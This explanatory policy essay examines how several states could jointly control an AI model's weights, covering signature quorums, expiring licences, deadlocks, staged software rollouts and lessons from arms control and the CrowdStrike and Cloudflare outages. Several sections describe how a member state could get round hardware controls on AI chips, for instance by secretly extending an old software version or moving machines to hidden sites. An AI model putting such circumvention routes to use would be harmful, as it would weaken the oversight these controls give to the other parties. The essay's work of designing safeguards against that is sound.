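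A rule that lets the quorum rise but never fall would better protect the secrecy of the weights. But if the quorum reached seven of seven, one lost key or one hostile government could lock the weights permanently.

Unequal quorums would give some of the same protection without making any decision permanent. For example, five members could add a restriction on how the model may be used, but removing a restriction would take six. Two members could then keep an outdated restriction in force, but the others could still try to persuade one of them to change its vote.

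## What happens when members cannot agree on an update?

If too few members sign an update, the machines need a rule for what to do in the meantime. They can keep running the old version, stop releasing the weights, or switch to a restricted mode. The members have to choose this default before a dispute begins, because it determines which of them can delay an agreement without much harm to their own interests.

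Keeping the old version favours members who like the present rules, along with any member secretly exploiting a flaw in the code. Agencies that rely on the model would notice no change. But three of seven members could keep a known flaw open indefinitely by not signing the repair.

A lock favours the members who need the model least, such as a state with a comparable model of its own. Under the five-of-seven policy, three members can already stop new uses of the weights by refusing consent. A lock would also end uses that five members had approved earlier, and by then a government might depend on the model to run its tax office. Ansari describes a milder version, in which an expired licence slows the chip down instead of stopping it.

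A restricted mode could keep existing services running but prevent anyone from retraining the model. That would favor members who are content with the current model over those who want to build the next one.

### Updates with an expiry date

To lock a machine reliably, the members need a permission that runs out unless somebody renews it. Petrie and colleagues point out that a "stop" command would not work, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command.

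Aarne and Petrie use expiry dates in their basic design for rules on AI chips, which works as follows:

1. Every approver, probably a major state or bloc, must sign each update.
2. Each update states its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock in the device measures it. If the time runs out and the operator has not installed a newer update, the device locks.
3. A smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the lifetime of the current version.

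They suggest lifetimes of about a month at first, when bugs are most likely, and longer ones as the software becomes stable. Lifetimes might have to shrink again if AI developed so quickly that the rules needed frequent changes.

The third rule protects against an approver using the expiry date to extract concessions. Suppose three approvers are running version 20, which expires on 30 June. Two of them want to install version 21, but the third demands a larger share of the computing time first. Without extensions, the third approver can lock every machine by refusing to sign anything, and its bargaining position improves as the date approaches. If two signatures can extend version 20 until September, the third approver has much less leverage, because it can still block version 21 but can no longer stop the whole system.

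Some software already expires this way. According to Zcash's *Release Support*, each release of zcashd, a program that runs the Zcash cryptocurrency network, generally worked for 16 weeks, then shut down and would not restart. New releases came out about every six weeks, so the next one could be almost ten weeks late before users lost service. Members of a weight-control system could plan an update every month and have each one expire after three months, which would leave two months to settle a disagreement.

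zcashd's developers regarded each upgrade as a user's renewed consent to the network's rules. That was reasonable because anyone who disagreed could get a different version of the program elsewhere. A weight-control system's hardware accepts only code that the members have signed, so a member that installs an update to avoid a lock has not consented in the same sense.

Members can also arrange to learn of a refusal early. Petrie and colleagues suggest that participants in fixed-term voluntary commitments promise to renew them well before they end. If a version expired on 30 June and members had to approve a successor or an extension by 31 May, they would have a month after a refusal to negotiate or move essential services elsewhere.

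The way a licence measures time also affects which chips keep running during a deadlock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers counting a chip's operating cycles instead of using a clock, but warns that an operator could secretly leave the chip idle to save up time. A member planning a deadlock could then keep its chips running after everyone else's had locked. In Petrie's off-switch design, the remaining allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a power cut during a dispute would stop a chip that still had weeks left on its licence.

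### How many signatures should an extension need?

With three approvers, no number of required signatures for an extension is entirely safe. If one is enough, any approver can keep the old version running for itself. If all three must sign, any one of them can again lock the system. Aarne and Petrie note that if two must sign, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third.

A complete lock would also stop the pair's own machines. But the pair could sign an extension and withhold it from the third approver. Their machines would keep running, while the third approver would be locked out because its signature alone would not be enough. Petrie's off-switches would make this easier, because each licence is issued for a one-time number from a particular circuit, so the pair could renew licences for only their own chips.

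A public log like CHAINIAC's would prevent this for extensions that apply to every machine. If machines accepted an extension only after it appeared in the log, the third approver could copy it from there. Licences for individual chips would need a further rule, such as issuing them to all members at the same time.

With seven members and an update quorum of five, the numbers are as follows:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals needed to lock the machines | Fewest members who must sign both a new version and an extension of the old one |
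|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If two signatures were enough to extend an old version, the two members who had voted against an update could keep extending it and never comply with the new one. If three were required, at least one member that had signed the new version would also have to sign the extension, but two separate groups of three could still extend different versions. If five were required, the extension rule would add nothing, because five members could already approve the old code again with a later date.

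Requiring four approvers is the best choice for seven members because any two groups of four share a member and three members cannot lock the machines. The public log is still necessary, as it is with three approvers, because any four members could sign an extension and withhold it from the other three.

Four members could also extend the same version repeatedly, which would make the expiry date mean little. The members could allow four signatures to extend a version twice, by a month each time, and require five after that. This would give a minority of three some influence over a long dispute without letting it cause a sudden lock. Aarne and Petrie mention that some might welcome this influence, because a group could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

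An extension installs no new code, but it can keep a dangerous flaw in use. Suppose version 20 counts one member's signature five times. If four members extend that version, one member could still access the weights alone. Three of the other members could stop the release of weights until they had a repair by turning on the switches described earlier, which only five members can turn off.

### Extending the old version in secret

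Aarne and Petrie also warn that members could approve an update and secretly keep using the old version. Suppose the members learn that the model can help people design weapons, and all seven approve a stricter version 21 of the software. Four of them also secretly sign an extension of version 20 and keep using it in some of their data centres, where the machines cannot detect that version 21 exists. Those four can then use the model without the new restrictions, while the other three follow them.

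One remedy is to require more signatures for an extension, but this also makes it easier to lock the machines by refusing to sign. Another is to combine remote attestation with rollback protection, so that each member could prove its machines had moved permanently to version 21. However, a member could move some machines to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit. The others could deny the missing machines a licence, but this would achieve nothing if the conspirators had enough signatures to issue one themselves.

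The third remedy is to keep each member's signing key inside a device that will not sign conflicting statements. The device would put a serial number or a date on everything it signed. After signing version 21 to take effect on 1 July, it would not sign an extension of version 20 beyond that day. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Such a device needs to hold the only copy of the key. Petrie and Aarne make the related point in *Technical Options* that proving a member had not signed an update would probably require evidence from every device containing its key. But a sensible government keeps a backup in case of fire, and the backup could sign the conflicting extension. The backup device could instead hold a standby key of the kind described earlier, which would be useless until a quorum activated it.

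These devices also work only if the extension quorum is high enough. If two signatures were enough to extend version 20, two members that had never signed version 21 could extend it, and their devices would not block them. If an extension requires four signatures, at least two would have to come from members that have already signed version 21, and their devices would block those signatures.

The hourly messages that CHAINIAC's witnesses sign could provide a further safeguard. A machine could require a recent message before accepting an extension, and reject the extension if the message named a newer version. The conspirators would then have to corrupt the witnesses too. Someone would have to carry the messages to machines with no network connection.

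### A member that has escaped the controls

A member that finds a way around the controls on its own machines has an obvious reason to block the update that would fix the flaw. If versions expire, it may also be able to refuse extensions, so that the other members' machines lock while its own keep running. It would then have the only usable copy of the model. Aarne and Petrie describe this as an especially dangerous form of hostage-taking.

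If every update needs all seven signatures and the current version cannot be extended, one member can cause a lock by refusing to sign. If any four members can extend the current version, that member needs three allies to cause a lock. But an extension also keeps any flaw the update was meant to fix, so the members still need an update quorum low enough to install the fix without that member's signature.

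The best default therefore depends on whether the offender has already copied the weights, which the other members may not know. A lock may stop an offender that is still trying to copy them, but if it already has a copy, a lock mainly harms everyone else.

In a second appendix, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would gain by breaking an agreement. Two powers cooperate, and each values this outcome at 1. If one of them breaks the agreement, a race begins. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe and q is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins when there is no catastrophe, cheating pays when

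W × (1 − p) × q > 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold falls to about 0.56.

Under an agreement that relies on verification alone, the honest side can drop its own restrictions as soon as it detects cheating, so q stays fairly close to one half. If the machines enforce the rules, the honest side must first find its own way around them, which gives the cheater a longer lead. A lock would lengthen that lead further by leaving the honest side without the AI model. Aarne and Petrie's model also makes agreements look somewhat too stable, as they acknowledge, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe.

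### A restricted mode to fall back on

A fallback ruleset would limit the harm from a lock. Petrie and colleagues call it a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee that some kinds of computing are always allowed. Chips in groups too small and too poorly connected to be dangerous could run anything. Larger groups could run only workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a specific model with specific safeguards.

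Aarne and Petrie think a generous fallback could make extensions unnecessary, because an expired version would no longer be a disaster. States might also be more willing to give up a veto over updates if they could reject a new rule and use the fallback instead.

The allowance for small groups of chips does not suit jointly held weights, because a single server that runs arbitrary code on readable weights could copy them. But a weight-control system could use the second kind of permission. During a deadlock, it could let uses that five members had already approved continue under the same safeguards, while blocking new uses, retraining and any transfer of the weights.

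The main objection to a permanent fallback is that nobody could reliably repair it. *Technical Options* warns that fixing a security flaw in it would require the users' cooperation. In a weight-control system, the fallback software would handle the decrypted weights, so a flaw could expose them. Members who knew of the flaw could trigger the fallback by prolonging a dispute until the current version expired.

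Letting five members update the fallback would allow them to repair it, but also to remove a service that the other two need. For jointly held weights, that risk is worth accepting because the same five can already change the rest of the enforcement software. A permanent fallback would therefore give the other two little protection, and it would leave a permanent weakness.

Petrie and colleagues also warn that permanent approval of a model is risky because its full potential for misuse may become clear only long after its release. They add that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine the joint rules. The right level of access is also hard to set, because a generous fallback leaves the members with little control and a very restrictive one is almost the same as a lock. Aarne and Petrie expect the technology to be too difficult for early versions of FlexHEG. They also doubt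 that major states would accept a fallback that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

### Should a member be able to stop everything?

Aarne and Petrie also consider treating a member's power to stop the system as desirable. Advanced AI could affect everyone and perhaps threaten humanity's survival, so it may be right to develop it only while all the major parties consent. They suggest applying the veto to chips used for research and giving chips that run finished models a fallback, so that a refusal would pause research without cutting off public services.

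Those purposes may be hard to separate. A capable model can help design its successor while answering ordinary requests, and the machine may be unable to distinguish this from other technical work. A member that had escaped the controls could also use the veto to stop its rivals.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the researcher Heim's observation that a remote off-switch could discourage even allied countries from using controlled chips. It warns that governments could deny access for political reasons, and proposes that several parties should have to authorise slowing chips down or revoking their licences, with a tamper-evident record of each action.

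Expiring licences complicate that proposal, because a group can stop the machines by doing nothing. The number of refusals needed for a lock is as important as the number of signatures needed to revoke a licence. Under the four-signature rule for extensions, four of the seven members must refuse to cause a lock. The rules could also require members to record a signed yes or no, with reasons, so that nobody could pass off a deliberate refusal as a delay.

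Members that can block an update may come to dislike having that power. In 2019 Electric Coin Co. gave the Zcash trademark to the Zcash Foundation under an agreement that required both organisations to approve any network upgrade. The company later decided to leave the agreement. In *Ending the Zcash trademark agreement will increase decentralization and resilience*, it complained that the agreement concentrated power in two organisations and that there was no standard way to establish what the community wanted. It did not report a deadlock. If the company left without negotiating terms, the foundation would become the trademark's sole owner. A similar exit rule for AI weights would let the remaining members continue without giving the departing member a copy.

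### Deadlocks over shared equipment

No weight-control system exists, so the closest comparisons come from arms control. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, and they have to agree on how many flights each may make. No regular flights took place in 2018 because Georgia refused any distribution of flights that included a Russian flight over its territory (BITS, 2018). The two countries had been arguing for years about flights near South Ossetia and Abkhazia, and Georgia had suspended Russia's right to observe its territory in 2012 (The Wilson Quarterly, 2021).

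A dispute between two members stopped the regular Open Skies flights, which normally number about a hundred a year. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* reports that the members agreed in October 2018 on flights for the following year. If the previous year's numbers had applied until the members agreed on new ones, other countries could have continued their regular flights.

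A dispute over an equipment upgrade arose under the same treaty in September 2018, when the United States declined, without explanation, to certify a Russian aircraft with an improved digital camera. It reversed its decision within days (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*).

Monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme shows what can happen when permission expires. In February 2021 Iran ended inspections that went beyond its basic safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It let the agency's additional monitoring equipment keep recording for up to three months, and the two sides later extended this by one month, to 24 June. On 25 June, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) recorded that Iran had not said whether the arrangement would continue.

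Iran let inspectors service the equipment that September but refused them access to a workshop that made centrifuge parts, according to the IAEA's September 2021 report of the same title. In June 2022 Iran announced the removal of the equipment, including 27 cameras. The IAEA warned in its June 2022 report that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the interruption lasted no more than three to four weeks, but that a longer one would require much stricter measures. The dispute has since become far more serious. By November 2026 Iran had not admitted inspectors to the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

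In 2021 and 2022, the expiry dates put pressure on the inspectors, because Iran could continue its nuclear work when the monitoring stopped. A weight-control system can instead put pressure on members to renew the monitoring, because the machines in a member's data centre could stop releasing the weights if the monitoring there lapsed.

The arrangement with Iran also included a useful way to continue monitoring during a dispute. The cameras' recordings stayed in Iran under seals from both sides, so the agency could hope to examine them after a settlement. The machines in a weight-control system could likewise keep encrypted records that only a quorum could open. A member could then refuse inspection for a time without leaving a permanent gap in the others' knowledge.

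## How should an approved update be installed across member states?

Members should install an approved update in stages, starting with machines that do not hold the real weights, to limit the damage from a faulty version. They should then all switch to any new rules at one agreed time, so that the last member to install the update cannot keep using the old rules after the others have stopped.

### How a staged rollout works

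In a staged rollout, operators put a new version on a few machines, watch them for a set time, and extend it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from US and Australian government agencies, describes the usual order:

1. Developers test the version on machines like the ones their customers use.
2. The company's own staff use it.
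3. A small group of customers or servers, called the canary group, receives it.
4. The company extends it to larger and larger groups, and can halt the rollout at any point.

The guide applies this to settings as well as code. It also advises companies to decide in advance what error rate is acceptable and to rehearse emergencies.

The waiting time matters as much as the size of the group. Suppose seven members have 100 machines each, and a new version has a fault that crashes one machine in 100 each day. If seven machines run it for one day, the chance of seeing a crash is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. Two weeks on the same machines raise the chance to 63%, and a week on 70 machines raises it to 99%.

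Staging works well against crashes because a faulty version on 1% of the machines interrupts only 1% of the members' service. It does much less against leaks, since a version that copies the weights would leak all of them from that same 1%. The test machines should therefore hold dummy weights, such as random numbers in a file of the same size, and have no access to the real key. Testing still can't replace the review before signing, because a back door could stay inactive until it found the real weights. The altered website at Bybit similarly behaved normally until Bybit's signers arrived.

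A vote counter that wrongly approves requests doesn't crash, so operators also need to send the test machines requests that they should refuse, such as one with only four valid consents, one with the same member's consent five times, and one signed with a revoked key. In the next stage, the new counter could run beside the old one on real requests, with only the old counter able to release the key. The rollout would halt if their results differed in a way the members had not expected.

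### Two outages caused by data files

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty data file that crashed Windows devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that about 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the data files the program used to detect new attacks, because the company wanted to send those out quickly. It described them as configuration data, not code. It trusted the July file because an automatic checker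 had passed it and four earlier files of the same type had worked.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a file type with 21 fields and a program that supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the earlier files, the last field accepted anything, so the program never looked for a 21st value. One entry in the July file required that value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The automatic checker had wrongly assumed there would be 21 values.

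CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. By 29 July the number of machines online was back to about 99% of its usual level. CrowdStrike now sends data files to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. It also corrected the number of values and made the program check the length of its list.

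Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025. A change to a database's permissions put duplicate entries in a file used to detect bots (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally listed about 60 features, and the traffic software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software failed when the file went to every machine in the network. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

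The fault was harder to find because engineers were changing the database gradually. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that had already changed. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. In a weight-control system, a half-finished rollout could look like sabotage by another member. Every error report should include the machine's exact software version and settings, so that members can check whether the faults occur on the updated machines.

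Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had a second outage after rushing out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) attributes both outages to configuration changes reaching the whole network within seconds, whereas new software had to pass several checks first. In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished extending gradual release, monitoring and automatic reversal to configuration changes for products that handle customer traffic.

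Members of a weight-control system should likewise send settings, key lists and data files through the same stages as code. If a machine can't read a new file, it can keep using the last good one, as Cloudflare's machines now do. If it has no good file, a machine that guards weights should refuse the request, whereas a Cloudflare machine may let traffic through unchecked. An old list of members may include a stolen key, so the machine should use the list only until it expires.

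### Who goes first, and who goes last?

Cloudflare often sends changes to its free customers first and its most critical customers last. Member states are unlikely to agree on which of them should go first. The first to install is exposed to faults that testing missed, and may lose a service its government relies on. Waiting gives the last member a better-tested version, but leaves a known flaw open on its machines for longer.

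Installing an update last can also be an advantage. Aarne and Petrie point out that if machines cannot return to an earlier version, a state could secretly delay an update until the others had installed it, and would then be the only state able to break the new rules. For example, if version 21 bans using the model to find weaknesses in other countries' networks, the last state to install it could keep looking for weeks after the others had stopped.

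The members have three main options:

| Order | Who bears the early faults | Who can use the old rules longest | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | All members, on all their machines | Nobody | One fault can stop the whole system |
| Members take turns going first | A different member each time | Whoever is last that time | Updates differ in importance |
| A few machines from every member first | All members, on a few machines each | Nobody, if all finish together | Every site has to run two versions |

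Taking turns to go first is fair only if every turn matters equally. A member could go first for a minor repair and last for an important restriction. If members knew the order in advance, they might also hurry or delay a controversial update to suit their own position. Drawing lots after the vote would prevent this, but one member would still be last.

It is best to install the update first on a group of machines drawn from every member. One machine from each of the seven members would make up 1% of the 700. This group would cover different power supplies, networks and hardware, which faults often depend on. It would also make false reports easier to detect. If only one member had the new version, it could invent a crash to delay the rollout or hide one to speed it up. If all seven have it, they can try to reproduce each other's results.

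This arrangement needs adjusting if machines are unevenly spread across members. Half the data centres in Forethought's proposal would be in the United States, and some members might have none. A member without a data centre could still run a test machine with dummy weights to see for itself how the new version behaved.

### Running two versions at once

During any staged rollout, old and new versions run side by side, so the members have to decide which version's rules apply. Suppose version 20 allows any use with five consents, and version 21 requires six to retrain the model. If each machine applied its own version's rule, a retraining request with five consents would fail on an updated machine but succeed on an old one. Requesters would send it to an old machine, so the looser rule would in effect apply everywhere.

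The members can avoid this by separating installation from the change of rules. Version 21 would contain both rules and a switching date, such as 1 July. Until then, every machine would apply the old rule, including those already running version 21. From 1 July, updated machines would apply the new rule, and machines still running version 20 would no longer receive the key. A request not carried out by that date would have to satisfy the new rule, even if it already had enough consents under the old one.

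CCF, the framework for consortium computing, follows a similar order. In Microsoft's upgrade procedure, members change the constitution only after operators have replaced all the old nodes. The constitution is in the shared ledger, so a new voting rule applies to the whole service at once.

A common switching date brings back the danger of changing every system at once. The faulty code behind the CrowdStrike outage had been on customers' machines since February, but nothing used the missing 21st value until July. The new rule in version 21 could have a similar dormant fault. The test machines should therefore run with their clocks set past 1 July, so that they apply the new rule for several weeks before the real switch.

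Keeping the old rule until the date also lets five members retrain the model in June, knowing that they would need a sixth consent in July. If that would be dangerous, the members should restrict retraining at once with the emergency switches described earlier and install the permanent rule afterwards.

The two versions also have to work together. A majority of CCF's nodes must agree to each change to the ledger, including the admission of a new node, so Microsoft recommends replacing nodes one at a time. If the operators of a three-node service stopped two nodes at once, the remaining node could not form a majority or admit replacements. During a careful upgrade, users can read data throughout but can't change it for a few seconds each time a new node takes the lead.

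Not every pair of versions is compatible. Microsoft's *Release and compatibility policy* guarantees that nodes can work together if they run different patches of the same major release, or the last patch of one major release and the first version of the next. Microsoft's *6.x to 7.0 Migration Guide* requires at least version 6.0.21 before an upgrade to 7.0. A member several releases behind may therefore have to install an intermediate version first, and the others should keep that version on the approved list until that member has installed it.

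Remote attestation needs a similar overlap. *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (2025), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, recommends accepting both the old and new measurements, starting before the first installation. Operators then remove the old measurement if the rollout succeeds, or the new one if it fails. Without the overlap, machines that had not yet been upgraded would fail the check and stop working. For jointly held weights, the overlap should have a fixed end date, because until then anyone running the old version can still get the key.

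### Making sure that everyone installs it

Each member could report which version its machines were running, with remote attestation as evidence, and face penalties if it fell behind. Aarne and Petrie consider this feasible in some cases. But a member could leave some machines out of its reports, and penalties might come too late to prevent a leak.

The machines could instead enforce the update through the periodic licences described earlier, which state the lowest version that may run. After the rollout, the members would raise that minimum from 20 to 21. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests renewing a licence only after auditors receive evidence that the chip followed the rules.

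The length of a licence determines how long a member can put off an update and how many renewals the machines need:

| Length of licence | Longest that an old version can run after the minimum rises | Renewals a year for 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | About 255,000 |
| 1 week | 7 days | About 36,000 |
| 30 days | 30 days | About 8,500 |
| 90 days | 90 days | About 2,800 |

Computers can handle any of these numbers, so the main difficulty is reliability. With one-day licences, a fault that stopped renewals for a day would stop every machine. Sites with no network connection would need someone to deliver a licence every morning. The renewal service also must not depend on the machines it licenses. During Cloudflare's November outage, some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. If members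 ran the renewal service on the weight-control machines, a lock could prevent them from issuing the licences needed to unlock those machines.

For planned updates, members can avoid this trade-off by making every licence issued in June expire on 1 July. All the machines then need a new licence on that date, even if licences normally last 30 days. Members get no such warning of an urgent repair, so an uncooperative member can keep using a flawed version for up to the full length of an ordinary licence. A one-week licence seems a reasonable compromise, because it leaves time to repair the renewal service if it fails.

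Raising the minimum should require five signatures, as part of approving the update. For routine renewals, each member could run a server that signs automatically. Four of the seven servers would have to sign, for the same reasons that apply to extending an old version.

### The Internet Computer's two votes

The Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs programs on independently owned machines, already approves and installs software versions in separate steps. Its machines, called nodes, form groups called subnets. People who have locked up some of the network's tokens vote on its software.

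Under the current rules in Internet Computer's *NNS proposal types*, one kind of vote adds a version to the approved list or removes it. The proposal identifies the version by its place in the source code's history and the hash of the installation file. A separate vote installs a listed version on a particular subnet. DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, explains in *Bringing clarity to ICP upgrade proposals* that the installation vote mainly concerns the order of installation. Experts check the nodes after each step and decide whether it is safe to continue.

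Within a subnet, all the nodes have to change versions at the same point in the blockchain, because different versions might compute different results. In the handover described in Internet Computer Wiki's *Replica Upgrades*, the old version processes everything up to an agreed block, more than two-thirds of the nodes sign a record of the result, and the new version continues from the next block. Slower nodes reach that block later, so the nodes don't all switch at the same time. According to the wiki, the interruption lasts a few minutes, though one user reported 10 to 15.

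The network generally approves a release once a week and then installs it on all the subnets, according to a reply to fesnavarro in *Subnet replica upgrade took 10–15 minutes, not ~2*. Even the fast procedure for urgent repairs proposed in March in *feat* (severin-amrein, 2026) would start with five subnets, one at a time, and require a person's approval after each. The rest would follow in groups of three, and the subnet that counts the votes would be updated last. Weight-control members should also wait until last to update their vote-counting machines, because they would need those machines to approve a repair.

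Two votes do not guarantee two independent decisions. In the discussion of DFINITY's plan, a member of CodeGov, a group that reviews new versions, said that the foundation's vote on new versions triggered about 93% of all voting power because most voters followed it by default. DFINITY's *Setting Up Neuron Following for Subnet Upgrades* describes installation proposals as needing approval from an automated system and at least one member of the release team. Requiring both approvals protects against a mistake by either, but it is closer to a company's internal control than to an agreement between rivals.

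The extra vote does not guarantee a cautious rollout either. In December 2025, a faulty upgrade went out to the nodes that connect users to the network's subnets. In the discussion of DFINITY's *Post Mortem*, the team said it had favoured fast rollouts for these nodes so that users would see the same features everywhere. It was considering updating one or two nodes first and waiting 24 hours.

### Does every stage need a vote?

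Members should not vote again at each stage of an approved update's rollout. If each stage needed five signatures, any three members could stop the rollout halfway. They could wait until their rivals had the new version and then refuse to let it reach their own machines. Having all members switch to the new version on the same date would remove much of the benefit of stalling, but the three could still block the repair of a flaw they were exploiting.

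The members should instead approve the whole plan when they approve the update. The message they sign would include the groups of machines, the waiting times, the checks and the switching date, as well as the program's hash. Each stage would then begin automatically if the machines had passed the checks. For a routine update, the plan might be:

| Stage | Machines with the new version | Minimum wait |
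|---|---|---|
| Test machines with dummy weights | 7 outside the service | 14 days |
| First group | 7, one from each member | 3 days |
| Second group | 70, ten from each member | 7 days |
| Everyone | 700 | 7 days before the rules switch |

Stopping a rollout should be easier than continuing it. The machines could halt it automatically if too many crashed or if the old and new counters disagreed. Any one member could also halt it for a week, because a single member may be the first to notice a problem. A halt should apply to every member's machines and postpone the shared switching date, so that no member can use it to delay a new rule for itself alone. Each member should have only one halt per update. After that, it should take three members to cancel the rollout, the same number that could have blocked the update's approval.

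After a halt, the members may want to return to the old version, which rollback protection normally prevents. One solution is to raise the version number stored in each machine only at the end of the rollout. Until then, a machine running version 21 could go back to version 20. This suits routine updates, where version 20 is still safe.

Waiting to raise a machine's stored version number would defeat the purpose of a security repair, because an operator could reinstall the flawed version during the rollout. Each machine should therefore raise the number as soon as it installs the repair. If the repair proves faulty, the machine should stop releasing the weights until the members sign a corrected version. Urgent repairs also need shorter waits during the rollout, since every machine that still has the flaw could leak all the weights. The members could reduce the risk by suspending releases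 on unrepaired machines and resuming them group by group as the repair arrives.
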